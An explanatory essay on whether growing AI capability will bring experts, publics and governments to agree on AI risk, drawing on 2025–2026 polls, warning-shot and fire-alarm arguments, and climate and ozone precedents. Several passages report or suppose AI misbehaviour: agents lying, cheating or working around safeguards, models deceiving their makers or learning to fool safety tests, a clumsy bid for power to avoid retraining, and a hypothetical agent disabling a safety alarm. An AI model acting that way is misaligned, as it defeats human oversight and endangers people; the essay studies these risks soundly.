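# Whether AI progress will bring society to agree on the risks of AI, and what stands in the way

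## What agreement on AI risk would mean, and where opinion stands

Consensus on AI risk is agreement among experts, the public, companies and governments on how dangerous artificial intelligence is and what to do about it. No such agreement existed in autumn 2026, and people who follow the subject disagree about whether it is coming. Some expect that as frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, built by a handful of companies) grows more powerful, its dangers will become clear and most people will roughly agree about them. Others expect the argument to continue until agreement comes too late to be useful.

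The argument over AI risk reached a wide public in 2023, and much of the early disagreement was between people who all thought AI was dangerous. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes heartfelt criticism of the letter from researchers who also work on reducing the harms of AI, and who thought it put speculative dangers ahead of damage the industry was already doing. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, issued a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear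 war, and it met the same objection.

Five groups matter to the outcome, because each controls something the others need. AI researchers supply the evidence and can decline to do the work. Companies decide what to train and when to release it. The public votes, buys AI products and can oppose new data centres. National policymakers write the rules. Rival governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, determine whether a country that restrains its AI development falls behind.

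These groups can disagree widely with each other even where each is fairly united. According to *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, 73% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the US public. For the economy the figures are 69% and 21%, and for medical care 84% and 44%. The experts are less worried than the public on these subjects, so consensus would not simply mean the public catching up with the experts.

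### Four levels of consensus

Agreement on a risk comes in four levels. Shared belief means people roughly agree on how likely the harms are and how bad they would be. Shared priority means they agree on how high the risk should rank among other problems. Shared policy means they agree on what to do and who should do it. Common knowledge means everyone accepts something, knows that the others accept it, and knows that the others know this too.

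The residents of a town below an ageing dam may all think that it has a one in fifty chance of failing within ten years and that a failure would drown the town. They share a belief about the risk, but they may still rank the dam below the school and the hospital in the budget. If they make the dam their top priority, they may then split between rebuilding it and draining the reservoir, and nothing happens. Even if nearly all of them come to favour rebuilding, each may think the neighbours would vote against the tax. No councillor will then propose it, and the town won't act on the policy its residents share.

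*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) uses the Institute of Risk Management's definition of a risk as the combination of an event's probability and its consequence. A belief about a risk therefore has two parts, and people who agree on one can disagree on the other. Two people can give runaway AI the same low probability and still disagree about the risk because one thinks it would cause extinction and the other thinks it would cause expensive disruption.

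Believing that AI is dangerous also doesn't commit a person to a particular response. Standard risk management allows four responses to a hazard: tolerate it, treat it, transfer it to somebody else, or terminate the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher point out that a company could fully accept the Center for AI Safety's warning and still tolerate the risk for now. The Future of Life Institute's letter called for termination, for at least six months, so a person could consistently accept the warning and reject the letter.

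The levels of agreement do not have to be reached in order. Bristow and colleagues find that their two camps support many of the same policy proposals, even though the camps disagree sharply about whether AI could ever escape human control. Sætra and Danaher mention a possible truce on audits of algorithms and bans on military uses. Such alliances exist but are probably fragile. People who agree on audits in general may disagree when the rules have to be written, because an audit for racial bias and an audit for the ability to break into computer networks test different things.

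### The kinds of AI risk

"AI risk" covers at least four kinds of harm. Job loss happens when employers replace workers with AI. Misuse means deliberately using AI to hurt others, for instance through fraud or hacking. Accidents are harms that nobody intended, such as a screening program wrongly rejecting applicants from one ethnic group. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Its worst imagined outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

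These risks differ in likelihood and scale. In an illustrative chart, Sætra and Danaher rate bias and discrimination as extremely likely but lower in impact than extinction, and runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact. They rate the environmental harm from data centres as highly probable, with a medium or low impact compared with activities such as construction. Both camps would change these ratings.

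People who say they worry about AI may therefore have little in common. The Associated Press interviewed several for *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, which ran in the Los Angeles Times. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, worries most about job losses, including his own, and pictures driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who uses AI to write assignments, fears for children and for privacy. Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, thinks AI could make people lazy and reduce their personal contact, though the speed of its development does not bother her. A law that satisfied one of them might do nothing for the other two, and it would not necessarily make a powerful AI system easier to switch off.

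Researchers are usually described as split between an "ethics" camp, which works on present harms such as discrimination, and an "alignment" camp, which works on keeping future systems under control. Bristow and colleagues consider this a caricature, but they do identify an underlying disagreement. The alignment camp generally thinks continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous systems that people cannot control at all. The ethics camp considers the probability of this negligible in the foreseeable future. The camps also differ in values. Alignment research tends to aim at protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research gives more weight to those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

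Many people fit neither camp, because they agree with one on some questions and with the other on others. The camps are divided over whether AI systems will soon do most economically useful tasks, whether generative AI is a real jump in capability, and whether the concentration of power in AI companies damages democracy. More capable systems would help to settle the first two questions but would help less with the third, and they would not settle how to weigh a present injustice against a future disaster.

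### American opinion in autumn 2026

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI in the country was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, while about a quarter were content with the pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly.

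This is limited evidence of shared belief, because people can think AI is moving "too fast" whether they worry about trucks, children or extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) gives better evidence, because the pollsters asked about kinds of harm. In a CBS/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. CBS also found that those who expect AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects, so some of the apparent fear of AI acting on its own may come from worry about wages.

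Concern has also grown slowly. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans each year whether the spread of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. In June 2026, 52% said they were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally concerned and excited. A year earlier, the figures were 50%, 10% and 38%.

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Democrats and Republicans gave these two aims similar weight, but Democrats put more emphasis on the environment, and Republicans on economic growth and competition with countries such as China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which 40% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent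 and another 37% called it very urgent.

These are all ratings of one aim at a time, so a respondent can rate every aim highly without giving anything up. Finding out whether people share a priority requires asking them to choose, and their answers depend a good deal on how pollsters frame the choice. On 12–15 December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI that manages potential risks to the United States and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose rapid advancement. That result suggests that the race with China has little influence on American voters.

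The CBS/YouGov respondents of the following September did not have to choose, and their answers were quite different. They wanted to slow AI down, though very few wanted to stop it altogether, and most also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China. Wording may not explain the whole difference between the two polls, since they were nine months apart and Fox sampled registered voters where CBS sampled all adults. But wording probably explains most of it, because another poll that made people choose also got a lopsided answer. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% chose safe development and 23% chose staying ahead. Fox's labels may also have influenced the result, since few people object to being careful. And a voter who picked care could have assumed that America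 would stay ahead anyway. Policymakers face the harder choice of whether to slow down if China does not.

There is even less agreement on policy, although most people want more regulation. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% the year before. CBS found that people want companies and government to manage AI together, and that more see the government's role as restricting AI than as promoting it. But voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll, who favored caution by eight to two, were split over who should oversee the technology: 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation at all.

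Americans have little trust in businesses, political parties or their government to handle AI. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% the Republican Party, and 39% neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped, and 31% of Americans approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%.

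### Opinion outside the United States

Two large surveys published within a week of each other in September 2026 measured different attitudes toward AI. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) found that people in 34 of 37 countries tended to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rather than more. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey in which more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones, also in 34 of 37 countries. These findings are compatible, because people can enjoy using AI and still expect it to eliminate jobs.

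Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) supports that reading. Across 32 countries, excitement and nervousness about AI were almost level, and often the same people felt both. Ipsos also notes that attitudes shifted sharply between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT launched, but have changed little since, and that opinion is changing more slowly than the technology. This is some evidence against the view that progress will persuade people by itself, although none of these surveys tracked belief in loss of control specifically.

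People in rich countries worry more about AI. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) compares the medians of 18 high-income and 18 middle-income countries. In the high-income group, 55% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs within 20 years and 40% were more concerned than excited, compared with 36% and 31% in the middle-income group. Part of the gap on jobs reflects uncertainty, as 34% in the middle-income group were not sure how AI would affect employment, compared with 22% in the high-income group. In the middle-income group, 28% had heard nothing about AI. Opinion there has yet to form and could go either way. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, also singles out Western countries for their high levels of worry in the Gallup data.

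Pew did not survey China, the country that matters most here, but other pollsters found little alarm there. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports that 40% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, in the United States call the dangers of AI "very serious", compared with about 13% in China. National wealth does not explain the difference, since India matched the American figure and Japan was at 12%. In a University College London survey covered by the South China Morning Post (2026), fewer than one in ten Chinese respondents worried that AI would make it harder to find a job.

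These numbers may not mean that people are calm. The magazine Asterisk accepts that Chinese enthusiasm seems real, but argues that an observer may be unable to tell hope from fear among people who remember how many workers lost their jobs in the 1990s. People may rush to learn AI because they dread being left behind by it. People who worry little about AI can also want it regulated. In a survey of students at elite Chinese universities published by the Jamestown Foundation (2024), the students were also largely unconcerned about AI's effects, but 85.3% of them wanted the government to regulate it. The sample is narrow and now old, but it is another example of people supporting a policy without sharing the fear that usually motivates it.

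### Common knowledge

Pollsters rarely ask people what they believe everyone else thinks, so the evidence on common knowledge is indirect. Big public events can create common knowledge, because people who watch them know that others are watching. The AI companies' own September 2026 calls for a slowdown may have created some, since 69% of Americans said they had followed news of the calls in a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times.

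The nearest thing to a measure of agreement between countries is whom people trust to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) found that across 12 mostly middle-income places, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, 35% the United States and 34% the European Union. When Pew asked the question in 25 other countries in 2025, the EU came first with 53%, followed by the United States with 37% and China with 27%. Because the countries differ, this isn't a trend, but it does mean that no government can count on the world to accept it as the regulator of AI. Trust also follows people's general view of a country. In Peru, 57% of those with a favourable view of China trusted it on AI, against 26% of those with an unfavourable one. New evidence about AI may therefore do little to change whom people trust.

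The two governments that matter most, those of China and the United States, have at least spoken in public. Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns on extinction risk and chose the memo's quotations accordingly. Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, the Los Angeles Times reports. Xi has stated a belief in public, but it would become common knowledge only if Washington were convinced that he meant it and Beijing knew that Washington was convinced.

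## The prediction that progress will persuade people, and the case against it

People who expect consensus on AI risk usually reason in four steps. AI systems grow more capable. As businesses and governments use them for more tasks, the systems fail in ways outsiders can see. Sceptics see the failures and change their minds. Institutions then respond, because nobody wants a catastrophe. The argument is appealing largely because it doesn't require anyone to be unusually wise or public-spirited.

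An early version of the argument appears in Luke Muehlhauser's *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013). Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, credited its structure to Carl Shulman, a fellow researcher, and presented it for the sake of argument. The argument is that visible signals will probably come before advanced AI, that political and business leaders will probably take safety measures if they do, and that leaders who take such measures will handle the arrival of AI well.

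Each premise had some support. Governments had dealt effectively with the risk from asteroids and were spending heavily on climate change. Selfish people also have more reason to prevent an AI disaster than to prevent a warmer climate. AI performance in fields such as vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly, so a sudden leap seemed unlikely. Leaders could find good advisers by crude methods such as looking for Nobel prize winners, and early AI systems could help make later ones safe.

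This only slightly reassured Muehlhauser, who thought that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, that there was more than a 10% chance of no visible signals, and that any safety measures would fall short. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI* (2013), he answered his own question with "probably not" and collected other people's opinions. One of the optimists, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, expected people to face a series of control problems, each slightly harder and more dangerous than the last, so that they would have practice by the time the stakes were very high.

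Two of the pessimists in Muehlhauser's collection accepted that people would see the danger but doubted that this would be enough. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, pictured a last-minute attempt to slow AI down that would probably come too late. James Miller, an economist, thought that rival countries might fully understand the risk and race anyway, since each would be tempted to speed up if it expected the other to go slowly.

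A person can find each of the four steps plausible and still reasonably expect society not to reach agreement. If each step had an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 41%. The 80% is only an illustration, and society could reach agreement by some other route.

### Evidence that warnings come and people respond

There is some evidence for the third step. In early 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that behaved aggressively towards users. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay written afterwards, describes two sceptics who changed their views. Russ Roberts, host of the economics podcast EconTalk, went from highly sceptical to more or less persuaded. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, became more worried but still did not think the models were really intelligent. His main concern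 was that OpenAI and Microsoft had rushed to release their products and pushed Google to do the same. Two people are a tiny sample, and Marcus mostly changed his mind about the companies.

The essay also describes a friend in machine learning who thought human-level AI was about thirty years off, if it ever came, and saw little point in discussing extinction yet. People whose only objection is that the danger is remote should become more worried as AI improves, but those who think capable systems will be easy to control have no such reason to change their minds.

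Warnings also look more likely now than they did to early writers on AI safety, many of whom expected AI to go from harmless to unstoppable with little in between. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* gives several reasons for the change. Companies often retrain and replace their models, so a model that expects to lose its present goals might make a clumsy bid for power before it is ready. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might overestimate its abilities and fail in public. Progress may also stall or come unevenly, which would leave more time for small failures before large ones.

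A visible failure would also make the politics easier, because governments respond more readily to events than to forecasts. Some company leaders have said they would respond too. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, readers commented that this seemed to be the kind of event the essay had described.

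### Cotra's version: consensus at the speed of AI

Ajeya Cotra made a more careful case for optimism in 2026 on her blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra is a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. She begins by explaining why science is slow. Researchers must publish their methods, let others repeat their experiments and submit to peer review, and meanwhile the community sets aside arguments that may well be correct. Courts similarly exclude rumours about a defendant, even informative ones, because admitting them would lead to worse mistakes.

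Because of these rules, scientific consensus can lag far behind the most farsighted scientists. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide emitted by human activity. Cotra thinks a scientific consensus took about eighty more years to form.

Strong evidence can bring people who started far apart to agree. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one person gives a claim a 1% chance and another gives it 50%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 moves the first to about 91% and the second to 99.9%, so they roughly agree. Evidence with a ratio of 3 moves them only to about 3% and 75%. Scientific procedure is good at finding strong evidence and getting everyone to accept it, but most arguments about future AI are no stronger than the evidence in the second example.

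Cotra does not want to relax the rules that make policymakers rely on established science, because she thinks doing so would more likely produce vaccine bans than good AI regulation. But she also thinks the rules have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI changes faster than scientists can study it. In 2025, METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make open-source programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to test tools from late 2025, programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they were afraid of having to do their normal tasks without AI. Their reluctance suggests that the tools had become useful, but it also prevented the experiment from measuring how useful they were.

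Cotra hopes that fast progress will also supply evidence quickly. Researchers used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and developers have since done all three. There are now thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating or working around safeguards. Cotra accepts that the evidence will almost certainly never be as strong as the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but she thinks it could still become strong enough, in time, for scientists to agree and for governments to adopt serious technical standards.

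This is more reassuring if science and institutions speed up along with AI. If AI progress doubles in pace, researchers may collect twice as much evidence each year but have half as many years before the systems become dangerous, so the total would be about the same. Peer review and legislation don't automatically speed up, so institutions could have the same evidence but half the time to act on it. AI tools might help scientists work faster, which would improve the odds of agreement in time. Cotra's claim is also mainly about scientists, and governments can ignore a scientific consensus for a long time.

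### The fire-alarm argument

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, argued that this kind of agreement would not arrive in time. The essay concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. It begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students answered questionnaires while the room slowly filled with smoke. A student alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

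The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone stays calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm people. A fire alarm solves this problem. Yudkowsky points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, yet people leave when an alarm rings. In his view, the alarm creates common knowledge, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

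He predicted that no event short of AGI itself would do this for AI. There would be plenty of warning signs, but people could always dispute what they meant. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they mostly learned that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. A sceptic can make the same argument about almost any later milestone.

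Experts might not see the big step coming either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. If the people who did the work were that wrong, researchers who don't know the leading project's latest results will do worse. At one panel, most of the AI experts had agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers. He concluded that their confidence about the coming decades was not based on any real model of progress.

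He also doubted that a clear sign would help much. What he calls the law of continued failure says that an organisation incompetent enough to ignore an obvious danger will not correct itself after the next shock either. This is too strong as a general rule, because organisations do sometimes improve after disasters. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, gives an example. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers identified the probable causes and rebuilt the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares reconcile this with the law by arguing that NASA already had nearly everything right before the fire. They think AI companies are much further from that, since the usual response to strange behaviour is to retrain the model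 until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

Nine years on, Yudkowsky's 2017 essay has held up fairly well. He imagined doubters pointing out, shortly before AGI, that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and people still disagree about what this means. The one exception is that he expected the heads of major laboratories to keep dismissing the danger, which is hard to reconcile with the companies' own calls in September 2026 for a slowdown.

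### Can agreement grow without an alarm?

In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), written for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace replies that society rarely has fire alarms of this sort, even for fires. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which participants surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats while a real alarm rang. People often leave when an alarm sounds, but she thinks this is largely because the alarm wakes them, the noise is unbearable, or someone in authority will be angry if they stay.

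Grace accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to act, but denies that it paralyses them. When there might be a fire, somebody asks whether that is smoke, somebody else goes to look, and concern builds as people compare notes. She thinks society handles larger risks similarly. For example, before scientists met at the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA to discuss the dangers of moving genes between organisms, concern had grown gradually. It began with a few people, and other scientists opposed them until the end.

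Grace and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky asks for common knowledge, which few causes have ever had, and laws pass without it. If a majority of voters and the right officials are enough, Grace's gradual process could work, though it might be too slow. Grace admits that the process does not look obviously up to the challenge, and public concern in the United States has so far grown only slowly.

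Her most practical suggestion is that people build a fire alarm for AI rather than wait for one to appear. A university can decide in advance that everyone must leave when the bell rings, so nobody who leaves looks frightened. Governments could likewise agree on what they will do if an AI system passes a particular test. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* recommends something similar, on the grounds that prior commitments help counteract panic and wishful thinking. But governments would have to choose the test while they still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

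### How people interpret a warning

Calling an event a warning shot implies a view of what it means, and people can agree on what happened without sharing that view. Suppose an AI agent that schedules maintenance for an electricity network switches off a safety alarm because the alarm keeps delaying its work, and a city loses power for two days. Reporters first blame a storm, and then the utility blames faulty software. Investigators find the real cause months later, when most people have stopped following the story. Those who still care might conclude that AI agents pursue their goals in dangerous ways, that the utility gave its agent too much access, or that the utility should have bought a better agent.

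Near misses are especially ambiguous. In a comment quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern points out that people can respond to a near miss by taking the danger seriously or by deciding it was overblown, since nothing bad happened. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, told his commanders it was a false alarm before he knew that it was. *People will try to make ASI*, an essay on a personal website, uses the incident as evidence that humanity handles such dangers badly and has been lucky. Someone else could use it as evidence that the safeguards work, because a sensible person was on duty.

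According to Yudkowsky and Soares, people could also reasonably say that an AI disaster is weak evidence about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. A superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster we survive will probably come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies could argue that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, or that a smarter model would have recognised the plot and refused to help. Both arguments could be right about the bioweapon, and both favour building more capable AI.

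People also get used to warning signs. *The Lemoine Effect* (2025), another supplement to the same book, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for saying that the company's chatbot was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each concern first, when the technology is still too weak to justify it. Others correctly dismiss the concern, and it is hard to raise again when the technology improves because people remember it as silly. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is happening with deception. Writers once expected that an AI lying to its makers would shock the world, but models now do it in laboratory tests and few people are shocked.

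Habituation is reasonable when many earlier warnings about the same thing have come to nothing. But AI systems keep changing, so a false alarm about a model from 2022 is weak evidence about a model from 2026. People may also have reacted more than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. They describe the response to past signs as a collective shrug, while *Preparing for a Warning Shot* says similar incidents meaningfully shaped the discussion, though neither offers a measurement.

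Developers also have an incentive to interpret warning signs mildly. *People will try to make ASI* points out that a company that took its own warning signs seriously might have to stop work on its main product, and an employee who did so might have to find another job. The essay also describes the temptation to keep training a model that fails a test for dangerous behaviour until it passes. The model may have become safe, or it may have learned to fool the test. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say that because of these incentives, experts will never agree on what any single observation means.

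That is probably too pessimistic, since many experts don't work for AI companies. Interests can also lead people to overstate the risks. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* mentions the complaint that researchers who believe the risks are very high have a motive to play up ambiguous results. An outsider who suspects both groups of slanting the evidence may trust neither. Members of the public may not even see the same evidence. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that different political groups now get their picture of the world from different algorithms.

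### MIRI's eight criteria

In 2026 MIRI proposed eight criteria for judging whether an event would work as a warning shot, meaning one that leads to effective action. It concluded that people should not wait for a warning, which fits its call for an immediate halt to frontier AI development. The criteria are still useful to people who reject a halt, although they would count less drastic measures as effective action.

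The event must be likely, because a hypothetical disaster won't persuade anyone who isn't already worried. It must also happen while people can still prevent the larger catastrophe.

An incident must be visceral to make an impression. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security community remembers it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier in the southeastern United States, was technically simpler and never touched the pipeline's controls, but it caused queues and panic buying, and the White House got involved. MIRI infers that disruption to daily life matters more than how sophisticated the attack is.

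To persuade people of AI's risks, an event should be sudden, so that many people react to it at the same time. Armed robots have not produced such a moment because each advance went only a little beyond the last, even when Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines in April 2026. The event should also be unexpected, because evidence changes beliefs only if people did not already predict it. Experts have predicted AI-assisted hacking for years, so another such attack would have to be unusually damaging, or use unusually capable AI, to change many minds.

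Attribution means that people believe AI caused the event, whether or not it did. If police robots suppressed a crowd, for example, the public might blame the manufacturer or the police department rather than the AI developers.

Backlash means that an event turns people against further AI development. Military successes tend to do the opposite. Ukraine's General Staff says robots have reduced casualties by up to 30%, and people who hear that are likely to want robots for their own army.

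The last criterion, response availability, is that somebody has a workable policy ready and is in a position to promote it. MIRI leaves this out when it grades particular events, because availability depends more on what advocates have done beforehand than on the event. Yudkowsky and Soares use the Iraq war to show how much it can matter. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to.

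### An AI-caused pandemic

MIRI's main example is a pandemic that someone causes with the help of AI. It sounds like an event that would persuade everyone, and it does well on several criteria. MIRI considers it plausible because AI has already increased the number of people who could develop dangerous pathogens, safeguards are imperfect, and nobody can reliably safeguard models that anyone can download. A pandemic would also be visceral, sudden and unexpected.

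Whether people would be persuaded in time is less certain. A severe pandemic could occupy governments completely while AI companies kept training models. By the time officials could turn to AI, it might be too late to prevent something worse.

It would be hard to prove that AI had helped someone cause a pandemic. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza began. Investigators would have to show that a person made the pathogen and that AI gave important help, and the pathogen might show no trace of either. The developer's records could settle the matter, but developers may keep a conversation only if their filters flag it as dangerous, and a filter that didn't block the conversation may not have flagged it either. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts or use a model that nobody monitors. A company that found the evidence might prefer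 to hide it.

Even if the outbreak were firmly attributed to AI, there might be little backlash. Doctors and governments would probably use AI to fight it, and companies could argue for better AI to detect the next one. Preparing for pandemics would be a sensible response, but it wouldn't restrain AI development.

COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent. By MIRI's figures, it caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Yet MIRI finds that governments did surprisingly little afterward to stockpile protective equipment, plan vaccine distribution, monitor wastewater or clean the air in buildings. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They thought even a small chance that such research had started the pandemic was reason enough to ban the riskiest work. By August 2025, the United States appeared inclined to stop publicly funding this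 research, but there was little or no global coordination.

The dispute over the virus's origin helps explain the lack of a ban on dangerous experiments, but not the lack of preparation, since masks and clean air help against a virus from any source. Politics probably explains more, because the pandemic turned public health measures into partisan causes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the politics of virus research may now be worse than before the pandemic. Governments were also busy dealing with the damage, and when it eased, many people wanted to stop thinking about it. The same things could easily happen after an AI disaster.

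### Climate and ozone

Climate change shows how long political action can take after a scientific warning. Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, 94 years before the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1990. That report only assessed the science, and binding limits took longer still. Counting from 1896 somewhat exaggerates the delay, because few people at the time had reason to treat the estimate as a warning.

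Agreement about ozone came much faster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Two years later the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the hypothesis, and Grace thinks its report prompted several national bans on CFCs. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed in 1987 on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, before scientists had completely settled what was causing the hole.

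The ozone hole helped because anyone could see it on a map and the harm was personal, since more ultraviolet light means more skin cancer. But the economics probably mattered more. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and they could develop substitutes for many uses. People who bought a refrigerator did not care which gas cooled their food. By contrast, fossil fuels ran most of the world economy, and replacing them meant changing how almost everyone lived.

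More evidence didn't reliably bring people together on climate change. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* cites research by the political scientist Deborah Guber on how American opinion split along party lines. As experts came to agree that humans were responsible, about half the public grew more sceptical. AI has not yet divided Americans as sharply, and majorities in both parties think it is developing too quickly.

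AI resembles the ozone problem in one helpful way. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, so regulators would not have to deal with millions of developers. In most other ways, AI is closer to the fossil fuel problem. No instrument measures how near the world is to losing control of AI, and AI has no obvious substitute. The general ability that makes a frontier model valuable also makes it potentially dangerous, so companies can't replace it with something harmless and sell the same product. Narrower systems could do some of the work, but customers would notice the missing abilities.

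## Eight weeks of debate between worried experts and sceptics

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagree about AI risk simply because they haven't heard the other side's best arguments. It recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about the chance of an AI catastrophe and had them spend eight weeks working through the disagreement together. At the end, they disagreed almost as much as they had at the start.

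The institute had found the same disagreement in a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an exceptional record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Both groups had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither persuaded the other much. Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had not absorbed the case for concern, while others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. Two papers by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the longer project that followed: *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and, in the journal Risk Analysis, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

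### How the project worked

Researchers call this format an adversarial collaboration. Opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in a relevant field, and all had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Because the institute picked people for their disagreement, the participants' forecasts do not represent the views of experts or forecasters in general.

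Everyone forecast how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed seven billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

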